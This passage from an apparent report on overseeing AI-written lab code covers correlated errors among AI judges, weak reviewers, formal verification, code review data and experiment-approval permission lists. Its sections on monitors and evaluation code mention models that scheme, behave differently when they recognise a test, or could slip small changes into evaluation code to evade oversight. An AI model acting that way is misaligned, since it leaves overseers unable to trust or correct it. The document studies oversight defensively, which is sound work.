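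If the author and reviewer tend to make the same mistakes, the reviewer will catch fewer of this author's defects than its record on other authors' code suggests.

Most measurements of such correlations come from models that act as judges and grade answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. On average, the errors of two models correlated at 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

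effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

The nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges at this correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time, about as often as its best member, whereas nine independent judges would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since the answer key records human opinions and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

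Other panels also provide less independent evidence than their size suggests. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* (2026), which graded product data, were equivalent to about 2.6, although the panel outperformed each of its members. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so using a reviewer from another developer helps, but much of the overlap remains. The overlap is larger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

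Better models may share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one multiple-choice dataset, when two models both erred, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Chance would give a third, since each question had three wrong answers. The agreement was higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This may be partly because the questions that strong models still get wrong have one especially tempting wrong answer. Whatever the reason, a lab that upgrades both its AI author and its AI reviewer may get fewer errors overall, but the reviewer may miss a larger share of them.

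Shared errors also affect how a judge scores other models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 models to more than 8,700 questions, without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, the largest Qwen 2.5 model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and only 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%. A judge without an answer key compares each answer with its own, so an error that it shares looks correct.

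The correlations found in grading quiz answers may not hold for reviewing research code. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closer to code review. A Claude model wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also could not verify the records of the same-model reviews, so the comparison is only suggestive.

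A lab may not want to send its most valuable code to a competitor's model, so its AI reviewers will often come from the same model family as the AI that wrote the code. For example, a Claude reviewer checks Anthropic's code, which is largely written by Claude.

### Weak reviewers of strong authors

When the author is a lab's newest model, an outside reviewer of equal strength may not exist, and the lab's other models are mostly older or smaller. An older model has a longer record, and its errors may overlap less with the author's. Goel and colleagues found a related benefit in training, where a strong model improved more by learning from a weaker model's answers when the two made different mistakes. But a weaker reviewer will usually miss more.

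Engels and colleagues set up four games in which one model had to avoid being fooled by an opponent. They used the results to estimate how often supervision would succeed through a chain of models, each supervising a somewhat stronger one. The chain had to bridge a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess in which a player with that advantage should win about ten games out of eleven. The estimated success rate was 52% in a debate game, where the weaker model judged between two stronger ones arguing opposite sides, and between 9% and 14% in the other three games. These models are old now, but the spread between the games suggests that a weak supervisor's chances depend heavily on how the lab sets up the task.

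An AI author that only makes mistakes should be easier to supervise than one that works against its reviewer. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had six older or smaller models review 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix known issues in open-source software. Hidden tests showed that 101 attempts had failed, 76 of them because something was missing. When the reviewers were given only the patch, the smallest accepted all nine incomplete patches in a trial set, and GPT-4.1 caught only 27% of omissions. Larger reviewers were not consistently better. When the reviewers were also given the results of the official tests, five of the six caught more defects and rejected fewer good patches. Two classified all 122 cases outside the trial set correctly.

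That perfect score is less remarkable than it sounds, because the same tests had determined which patches counted as defective. The experiment shows that a weak model can make good use of a decisive check. Because ordinary work has no official tests, Guo and colleagues also tried the pipeline with automatically generated ones. It caught 76% of the defects but rejected 66% of the acceptable patches. If a lab screened 1,000 changes this way and 20 were bad, people would still have to read the roughly 660 that the pipeline rejected.

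### When checking is easier than doing

A weak reviewer can keep up with a strong author when checking a result is much easier than producing it. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take years of computing, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying them. Likewise, it may take weeks to find an input that crashes a program and one second to confirm the crash.

Some programming errors show the same asymmetry. *Broken by Default* (2026) had models review their own programs for security holes. Each of the 89 programs had a hole that a logic solver had proved to be real, and the models flagged 70 of them. The models evidently had knowledge that they didn't apply while writing. Because every program was flawed, the test can't show how often they would have flagged sound code.

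Omissions are harder to catch. One patch in Guo's collection was supposed to make Django reject any value other than true or false in a certain kind of database query. The agent added a line that checks whether the value is one of these two. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to true, so Django still accepted it. Nothing in the patch looks wrong, and a reviewer would notice the problem only by working through the possible inputs, which is much of what the agent should have done. In 15 artificial cases, Guo and colleagues told the reviewers what was missing. The smallest model's catch rate rose from 7% to 100%, and GPT-4.1's from 53% to 100%. Both models could easily confirm an omission once they were told what to look for, so most of the difficulty was in working out what to look for.

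Formal mathematics is the extreme case of work that is easy to check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In practice, a computer does the checking. Lean is a programming language for such proofs.

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude. It was 17 million lines long, so reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take 590 days. The next day, the Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct.

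People could do this so fast because the only mathematics they had to judge was the statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had presented a formal version of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof, and experts had vetted the version in Mathlib. According to the joint announcement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that another check of all 175,187 files also found no errors.

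Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that people use several proof checkers in the hope that a bug in one won't be in the others. A lab that adds a second reviewer has the same hope. That hope became harder to rely on in 2026, when AI models found a series of bugs in Lean's checkers. Breitner therefore wrote a checker with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem. With that proof, it matters much less whether different checkers make independent errors.

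The statement itself can still be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3, but in Lean the natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. A proof can also establish less than its readers assume. OpenAI published 290 papers with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper had a Lean proof could easily have assumed that the proof covered the main theorem.

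The human share of the work is small only when the library already contains the necessary concepts. In a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very long theorem in algebra, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena had not heard of anyone who had carefully checked them all.

For most AI research, nobody has written down a statement to prove. A lab could specify what a piece of software must do and have agents prove that it does, as Anthropic has begun to do for software libraries. But there is no agreed formal version of "this experiment supports its conclusion" or "this model is safe to release". Proving a result also doesn't mean that people understand it. Mathematicians could rely on the Riemann result well before they could explain it. Rubinstein's readable account of the proof had reached 265 pages by November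 22 and still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses.

### Judging the output and judging the process

An evaluator who can't check work directly can ask where it came from. In an essay on automating alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, Carlsmith distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. Most readers can't verify a string theory textbook line by line, but they may still rely on it because they know something about the professors who wrote it. In practice, most evaluation considers both the output and the process.

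How well people can judge research from its output alone depends on the field. Some research aims to improve a number, such as how well a model predicts text, and anyone can see whether the number improved. Ordinary experimental science is harder to judge because people have to interpret the results, but they can settle many disagreements with another experiment or a calculation. Carlsmith contrasts both with conceptual research, such as philosophy, forecasts of the distant future and overall strategies for making AI safe. There, people can think and argue about a claim, but they can't run a test afterwards to find out who was right. Disagreements in these fields are widespread and tend to last.

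Suppose an agent writes an argument that a planned training method can't produce a deceptive model, and a second agent reviews the argument and finds it convincing. Without an answer key, the lab can't measure how often the reviewer judges such arguments correctly, so it can't show that the reviewer is competent. Given Goel's results, the reviewer's approval is weak evidence if the two models are similar.

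Carlsmith argues that if people could solve the alignment problem themselves, it follows only that they can recognise good alignment research by human colleagues. They may not be able to recognise it in an AI system's work, because they usually have good evidence that a colleague is trying to get things right, and much less evidence that an AI system is.

Labs can gather such evidence by studying how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks where people can check the results to tasks where they can't, and by examining what happens inside the model. These methods work less well if the model may be scheming, which means behaving well for now to gain power later. Labs then have to rely more on checking the output, so Carlsmith would rather use such a model for experiments than for conceptual work.

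Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful, because people can judge experimental alignment research about as well as other science, so labs could automate that part first. They could then use a very large amount of this automated research to improve the methods for judging the rest of alignment research, for instance by testing how much AI assistance helps human judges reach the right answer. But such tests need questions with known answers, and a method that works on those may fail on questions where nobody ever learns the answer. Carlsmith grants that it is unclear how far the methods will go.

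### Measuring a reviewer with planted defects

When a lab knows the answers, it can measure a reviewer's competence directly. It takes changes that people have carefully examined and found sound, adds a known defect to some of them, and gives the reviewer the mixed set without revealing which are defective. The lab then measures the share of defects the reviewer catches and the share of sound changes it rejects. It needs both numbers because a reviewer that rejects everything catches every defect.

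Guo and colleagues made their artificial cases by deleting one necessary piece from a correct patch. They removed a reference to another file, the inner workings of a function that still looked complete from outside, or one branch of the logic. The missing branch was the hardest to notice because the code still ran.

The number of planted defects depends on how high a catch rate the lab wants to demonstrate. If the reviewer catches all of them, the lab can be 95% confident in the following rates:

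| Catch rate of at least | Planted defects needed, all caught |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 98% | 149 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Demonstrating a 98% detection rate takes 149 defects if the reviewer catches them all, but 236 if it misses one. The lab also needs a separate test set for each kind of defect, because a reviewer that catches every data-handling error may still miss flawed experimental designs.

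Agents could plant thousands of defects in an afternoon to test a reviewer, but only the kinds of defect their model can come up with, and a reviewer from the same family is probably good at finding exactly those. A better test uses real mistakes the author made that got into the code and were discovered some other way, such as through a failed run. The reviewer's catch rate on these directly tests whether its errors differ from the author's, without estimating a correlation. The records of later defects that Chan and colleagues want labs to keep would supply such cases.

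For a panel of reviewers, the lab needs to know how often they all fail together. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a way to test this for fact-checking models, which is to give the panel deliberately corrupted factual claims and measure how often the judges accept the same false claim. Where that risk is high, an "accept" verdict from the panel is no longer enough, and the claim is checked against sources.

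The answer key can be wrong as well. When Shen and colleagues rechecked their 90 patches, they changed 11 of the labels. Seven patches labeled wrong had failed a test only because it required a detail the task never specified, such as the name of a helper function. If 2% of the labels in a test set are wrong, the lab can't tell a reviewer that catches 98% of defects from one that catches them all.

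Planted defects reveal less about honesty, since a model that recognises a test might behave differently in it. The planted changes therefore have to look like ordinary work and arrive in the ordinary queue. The lab also has to repeat the test whenever it replaces the author model, because the new model will make different mistakes. At nine cents a review, testing a reviewer on 149 planted defects costs about $13. If a person needs 15 minutes to confirm that each defect is real, confirming them all takes about 37 hours, however many changes the reviewer later checks.

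## Code review

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed change to shared code. The author, who may be a person or an agent, submits a set of added and deleted lines. Automated tests run, and a reviewer reads the lines and either asks for corrections or approves the change. Once approved, the change merges into the code that everyone else builds on.

Code review finds defects and teaches at least one person besides the author what changed and why. It also makes someone answerable, because a named person approves the change and has to explain it if something goes wrong. When people reviewed everything, one careful reading did all three, so there was little reason to distinguish them. An AI reviewer can find defects without anyone learning about the code or taking responsibility for it.

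### What Anthropic's reviewer catches

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed code change for bugs, security flaws and other defects. Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website, and found that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached users.

All of these bugs had got past the skilled engineers who wrote the code and whatever checks existed at the time. Catching a third of them in a review that takes minutes is a good result and a strong reason to add such a reviewer.

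Anthropic found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused incidents. This is not evidence that Claude could replace human reviewers, because the bugs that people caught never caused incidents and so are missing from the sample. Suppose there were 1,000 bugs, of which people caught 900 and the other 100 caused incidents. Claude would have caught 33 of those 100. If it would also have caught 95% of the other 900, Claude alone would have missed 112 bugs, hardly more than the 100 that people missed. If it would have caught only a third of the 900, it would have missed about 670. Anthropic's finding is consistent with both cases. In either case, people and Claude together would have missed 67.

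The finding also doesn't include a false-alarm rate. The sample is limited to website incidents, which are failures that somebody noticed. A bug in research code that makes one training method look slightly better than another causes no outage, so it would never appear in a sample like this. To learn how often Claude catches such bugs, a lab would have to plant some.

### How much people still read

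Bodkin and colleagues measured human review in the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations on GitHub. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Merged changes rose from about 54,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to 162,000 in the second quarter of 2026.

The share of ordinary changes that a person reviewed stayed near 80% throughout. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with visible signs of AI use, but this gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors. These figures count a change as reviewed if one person other than the author submitted a formal review within eight weeks, even if that person only clicked "approve".

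Comments are a better sign of attention. In early 2024, human reviewers left about four per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 46% of that level for changes without detected AI use and 36% for changes with it.

The comment rate could have fallen without reviewers making less effort. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor went from submitting about 6,300 lines a quarter to 17,700, or 2.8 times as many. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.8 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level. The actual declines are close to this, which suggests that reviewers gave about as much attention as before to far more code. The comparison is rough because the growth figure covers 337 regular contributors, while the comment rates cover nearly everyone. The study also counts only human comments, so AI reviewers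 may have raised some points first and left people with less to say. Some of the additional code is automatically generated files that nobody would comment on.

Human review declined most clearly for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in some quarter, often with automation tools. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and fewer than 30% by spring 2026. Some of the decline comes from projects that joined the sample later; in projects that were active throughout, the rate was around 40%. These accounts' share of all merged changes rose from 5% to 15% over the same period. Bodkin and colleagues defined the group by volume alone and did not check how much of its code AI wrote. Still, a project's review rate for ordinary changes can remain at 80% while a growing share of its code comes from accounts whose changes mostly go unreviewed by people.

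The data are only a rough guide to closed labs. Even in the last quarter, 17% of changes carried traces of AI use, while Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code. Many tools leave no trace, so the 17% is a minimum, but the projects were probably still at an earlier stage of automation. Open projects accept work from strangers, which is a reason to review more, but they depend partly on volunteers, who may review less. A lab could calculate the same rates from its own records. According to Bodkin and colleagues, no frontier lab has published measures of how well its people understand what agents produce.

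### How developers check an agent's code

Counts of reviews and comments can't show what reviewers do. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents at work. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote any code. They listed things it must never delete, worked out a plan with it, and divided the task into pieces small enough to check. They rarely watched the agent while it worked and did most of their checking afterwards.

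How closely the developers read code depended on what it was for. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. Another read and approved every line that would join a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions in meetings that relied on someone knowing exactly how the code worked. This developer read the code as much to be able to answer questions about it as to find bugs.

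Reading code for review is harder than it used to be. One developer who only wanted to change a font size first spent a long time working out an agent's code. When an agent fixes one problem, it may also change other parts, so the developer has to read the code again.

Many of the developers therefore took shortcuts. They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. They skimmed summaries and lists of functions. They also trusted agents in areas they didn't know. One developer, who had been new to the programming language Go a month earlier, shipped a feature written in Go after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another felt more confident when two agents gave similar answers, which is weak evidence if the agents share blind spots.

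The most defensible shortcut was to rely on tests. One participant argued that developers could treat the code as a black box if they took full responsibility for the tests instead and made sure these covered everything the product should do. Tests are usually easier to read than the code.

This works only as long as people check the tests. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* summarises an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who applied safety methods from aviation and nuclear power to a typical frontier lab. They warn that as agents write more of the code, tests and documentation, an agent's blind spots end up in the tests that should catch them. They also expect reviewers who read the agent's explanation of a change to accept its stated intent too easily. The analysis relies on what labs have said publicly, so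 it identifies ways review can fail but doesn't measure how often it does. A lab could reduce the second problem with little effort by having reviewers read the change before the explanation.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and the developers mostly gave agents small tasks. The findings may not reflect current practice at labs well, because agents now work for hours at a time and produce changes that are much harder to check piece by piece.

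A model can explain code to anyone who asks, perhaps better than its author could. But if a model reviews a change and nobody asks about it, no person understands the code any better. A model also can't be held accountable, because nobody can discipline it or take it to court, so the responsibility stays with whoever decided to rely on it. Accountability also affects how many defects people find. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. This effect is unlikely in someone who is responsible on paper for 200 changes a day but has no time to read them.

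### Replacing reading with proof

Formal verification can find defects without anyone reading the code. It proves mathematically that a program has a certain property for every possible input, whereas a test tries only some inputs. Someone has to write a specification, which states the property exactly, and a model of the machine that runs the program. A proof checker then verifies the proof, so people need to read only the specification.

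Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that he would much rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He thinks language models are well suited to writing proofs because their mistakes do little harm. If a proof is invalid, the checker rejects it and the agent tries again.

The main obstacle to formal verification used to be that a real program took experts years to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes software, feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes.

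OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that Anthropic automatically converted fuzz tests into formal specifications. Each test already implies that a piece of code should never crash, whatever the input. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB could make the programs fail. The proofs came to about 180 million lines. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed some 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

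EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees for the "123 verified libraries" apply only to 239 specific ways of calling them, on a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a relatively simple type of processor. The restriction to RISC-V may not last. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, a far more widely used processor type that is harder to model.

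A more lasting limit is that the proofs covered only crashes. Almost every program should avoid crashing, so nobody had to work out what to prove about each library. But a library that never crashes can still return wrong answers. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work, and these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a function that averages test scores but divides by the wrong number can run for years without raising an error.

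A proof can rule out bugs only if someone has specified exactly what the code must do. Occasionally a suitable specification already exists. For example, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, conforms to the format's published standard. Most of a lab's research code has no comparable specification.

An incomplete specification can be worse than none, because wrong code can then count as verified. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result isn't negative, a program that always returns 0 can be validly proved to meet it, even though it gives the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7.

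They also measured how reliable a "verified" label is. In one system that used Claude Opus 4.7, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs written for a standard set of coding problems. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a proof tied to a separately defined specification, mostly because the system's instructions did not require one. The researchers' own system did require one, but between 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

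Formal verification moves human effort from the code to the specification. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human labour went into statements and definitions, which people had to review over dozens of rounds. A complete cryptographic protocol can require auditing a thousand lines of formal statements, though the team found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) also see specification and modelling as the new bottleneck. They discuss how the head of Claude Code had a Claude model translate Anthropic's toolkit for building agents into formal language, which led to 16 changes that fixed bugs. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs but say it doesn't establish that the code is correct.

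A lab could still use proofs for some of its research code. For example, people can specify in a few lines that no example from the test set ever enters the training data, and agents might be able to prove it. A claim that a change makes training work better can't be specified and proved this way. Where a proof is possible, a person can read ten lines of specification instead of a 2,000-line change, and can reasonably take responsibility for those ten lines.

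### Sorting code by what a miss costs

Most changes will have no proof, so a lab still has to decide which ones people should read. If a model has already reviewed a change, a person's reading saves time on balance when

reading time < share of changes that are bad × share of those the model misses × share of those the person then catches × cost of a miss

Suppose 2% of changes are bad, the AI reviewer misses 45% of those, and a person catches half of the ones it misses. The 45% is the best reviewer's miss rate on the difficult Django patches that Shen and colleagues tested. People would then catch one bad change that the AI missed for every 222 changes they read. At 15 minutes per change, this takes about 56 hours, so reading is worthwhile if a missed bad change would waste more time than that. A ruined month-long training run is far above this threshold, while a broken script that wastes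 an afternoon is well below it.

The cost of a miss also depends on how soon anyone notices. This gives roughly four classes of code:

| Code | What a miss costs | How the lab finds out | Suitable review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway experiment scripts | One failed or misleading experiment | When someone repeats the experiment, if anyone does | AI decides, and people check a sample |
| Shared infrastructure | Outages and lost work for many teams | Usually within hours, because jobs fail | AI screens, and people also read changes that are hard to undo |
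| Training code | Weeks of computing, or a model with a hidden flaw | Often only after training, and sometimes never | AI assists, and a person reads every change |
| Monitoring and evaluation code | Wrong verdicts about models and agents | Possibly never, because a broken alarm is silent | AI assists, and people read every change and write the test cases |

Throwaway scripts are the easiest code to leave to AI, as the interviewed developers did with prototypes. But a colleague may later copy a script into a shared tool, or a larger project may build on its result. A script's class therefore has to depend on what currently relies on it, and someone should read the script before anyone bases an important decision on its result.

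A lab can often judge an infrastructure change by its effect. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that made one type of error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Having people read every fix carefully would have used up much of the time saved, and the error count already showed that the fixes worked. But it couldn't show whether any of them had opened a security hole, so people should still read some infrastructure changes.

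Training code gives less feedback. If a bug makes a model slightly worse, nobody has a bug-free version to compare it with. The lab may blame the training method and abandon a good idea. Even if it finds the bug, it may have to retrain the model to fully undo the damage.

### The code that checks everything else

A lab's beliefs about its models depend on its monitoring and evaluation code. Bodkin and colleagues give an invented example of how this can go wrong. A team builds a program that trains many versions of a model, scores them, and automatically passes the highest-scoring one to other teams. The score combines accuracy, a set of regression tests (which check that old abilities still work) and a safety measure. When a run stops early, the program fills in its missing results with the median of the completed runs, though the team's lead believes it excludes such runs. A version that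 never took the safety test could therefore receive the median safety score and rank first.

In this story, the automated tests had passed and someone had reviewed every change. No one noticed the flaw until auditors asked the team to explain the program without help from AI.

If the lab had instead let AI review everything, the reviewer might well have approved the same code, because replacing missing values with a median is common in statistics and looks sensible out of context. If the code's author was a model from the same family, it probably wrote the code for the same reason.

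AI review of evaluation code has a problem that better models don't solve. A lab trusts an AI reviewer because of its measured catch rate, and the program that measures this rate is itself evaluation code. Suppose a bug in that program counts every review that runs out of time as a caught defect. A reviewer that runs out of time on the hardest cases would then score very well, and the lab might let it approve changes to evaluation code, including the buggy program. Rerunning the measurement would produce the same high score. To find the bug, someone has to check the program against cases whose answers were established independently. Evaluation code is also where a model trying to avoid oversight could do the most damage with a small change.

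Having people review every change fails because it takes too many reviewers. If agents submit 1,000 changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to read, the lab needs 31 full-time reviewers. Perhaps 30 of the changes affect monitoring or evaluation, and those would get the same hurried 15 minutes as the rest. If people reviewed only those 30, four full-time reviewers would be enough to spend an hour on each.

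Even an hour of careful review might miss the flaw in the invented case, because it may not have been visible in any single change. One edit could have introduced the rule for missing values when all runs finished normally, and a later one could have allowed runs to stop early. Each would have looked harmless. A test with a known answer would have caught the problem. People could construct a run that stops before the safety test, decide that it must not be ranked, and block any change that makes the program rank it. The lab could also state the rule as a specification ("only completed runs enter the ranking") and ask an agent to prove that the program follows it. Both methods require a person to think of incomplete runs. Agents can suggest many such cases, but people should decide what the right answer is.

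It is also hard to say which code belongs in this class. An update to a shared statistics library can change every evaluation score even if the evaluation code stays the same. A lab can treat all the code its evaluations use as critical, but that may soon include much of the infrastructure. Running evaluations on fixed versions of that code would be more practical, because people would need to review it only when someone wants to upgrade.

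The team of four can cope if the number of changes stays near 30 a day. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers warn that labs tend to keep the same review requirements as volume rises. If agents submitted 90 such changes a day, the team would have 20 minutes for each, which is not much better than reading everything. For this code, it seems reasonable to make the agents wait for review. The delay would hurt the lab less here than elsewhere because it has reason to change its evaluations slowly anyway, since scores from before and after a change are hard to compare.

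## Approving experiments and judging their results

Bug-free code can still run an experiment that the lab should not have started. When people approve an experiment, they usually settle three questions with a single decision: whether it is safe to run, whether it is worth the computing power, and whether it serves the right aim. After it finishes, they must also judge whether to believe the result.

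Suppose an agent proposes to train a small model to give shorter answers because they cost less to produce. The experiment is unsafe if the agent's script could delete files that other teams use. It wastes computing power if a colleague ran the same test last month. It has the wrong aim if the lab's users want thorough answers. And nobody should believe a good result if some test questions were in the training data.

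Knowing one of these answers doesn't help much with the others. A script that runs for a minute can wipe a shared disk, while a month-long training run may be harmless and pointless. The questions also come up at different times, and some come up far more often than others:

| Question | When it needs a new answer | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Is it safe to run? | For each new kind of experiment | Before the run starts |
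| Is it worth the computing power? | For each large run, or each budget for small ones | Before the run has used much of it |
| Does it serve the right aim? | For each project, and whenever the measure of success changes | Before the project starts |
| Is the result believable? | For each result that other work will use | Before anyone relies on it |

People decide the aim least often, because all the runs in a project share it. If agents run 500 experiments for a project instead of 50, people still choose its aim only once. People could therefore keep making this decision even if agents become much faster, at least until agents also multiply the number of projects. That may already be happening, since Anthropic's staff propose far more new ideas and initiatives than the company can pursue.

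### Approval by class

A person who judges every proposal separately will soon have a backlog, as overloaded code reviewers do. A lab can instead decide once for each class of experiment whether to allow it. The permission lists that Chan and colleagues propose would cover actions such as changing production code, starting training runs, deploying models and opening sensitive data. The lab would also record notable exceptions.

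A list for experiments might look like this, using invented limits. A GPU-hour is one hour of computing on one GPU, the type of processor used to train most AI models.

| Proposed experiment | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 GPU-hour, on approved data, with no network access | Nobody, while the project stays under 300 GPU-hours a night |
| Up to 1,000 GPU-hours, otherwise the same | A model, and a person sees a list each day |
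| More than 1,000 GPU-hours | A person |
| Any size, with new data, network access or a changed scoring rule | A person, before it starts |

Without the nightly limit, an agent could split a large experiment into thousands of small ones that need no approval. The last row sends novel experiments to a person even when they are cheap. Software should work out which row applies from the job itself, including the machines it requests and the data it opens. If the software relied on the agent's description instead, a careless description would be enough to avoid review.

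Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working list of this kind for an agent's individual actions. The agent may read and search files without approval. It may also edit files inside its project, because people can review those edits later. A separate model checks nearly everything else. If that model refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in total, the agent has to stop and ask a person. Anthropic warns that this system can't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

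Models can also approve whole experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents look for ways to train ten faults, such as deception and flattery, out of small models. People set the aim by choosing the faults and the tests, and each attempt was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. Before a run could start, a Claude monitor read its code and checked it for rule violations, such as training on test data. Another monitor compared the code with the agent's written description. Any later edit to the code cancelled the approval.

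The agents proposed about 1,660 methods. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would have taken a person 415 hours, or more than ten working weeks. The arrangement worked partly because the experiments were so alike that a few fixed rules covered them. The monitor that approved the code was the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

A permission list may not match what happens in practice. Chan and colleagues caution that exceptions may be easy to get and that human approval may be perfunctory. Exceptions became common among users of Claude Code, for example. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of the active users of the command-line version had written standing permissions by June 2026, and that many of those permissions allowed nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started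 with the permission checks switched off. A lab that relies on a list should therefore compare it with its logs and count how many large runs started under an exception.

### Approving each step or interrupting

A person overseeing an experiment as it runs can approve each of the agent's steps beforehand, or let it work and interrupt when something looks wrong. Anthropic compared new and experienced users of Claude Code in a February 2026 study, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let the agent work without approving any of its steps in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

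People who approve more freely also interrupt more, because once they stop approving each step individually, they have to interrupt to stop anything. A user who is asked to approve each step can refuse a bad one and rarely needs to interrupt. So the rise in automatic approvals doesn't show that experienced users have stopped paying attention.

The study also doesn't show that experienced users pay enough attention. The Decoder stresses that they don't intervene much more often, and the difference of four percentage points is small. Some of the shift to automatic approval may only reflect settings, since Claude Code at that time asked for approval unless users changed the default. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more confident from the start.

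There is better evidence that approving each step works badly. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most single actions are harmless, so a high approval rate is partly justified. To test how closely people check requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests.

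An automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their approval would have raised the share caught from 89% to 89.6%. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so engineers at a lab would probably do better. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making the automated check the default. Even so, the difference is so large that step-by-step approval doesn't look like a good use of people's time.

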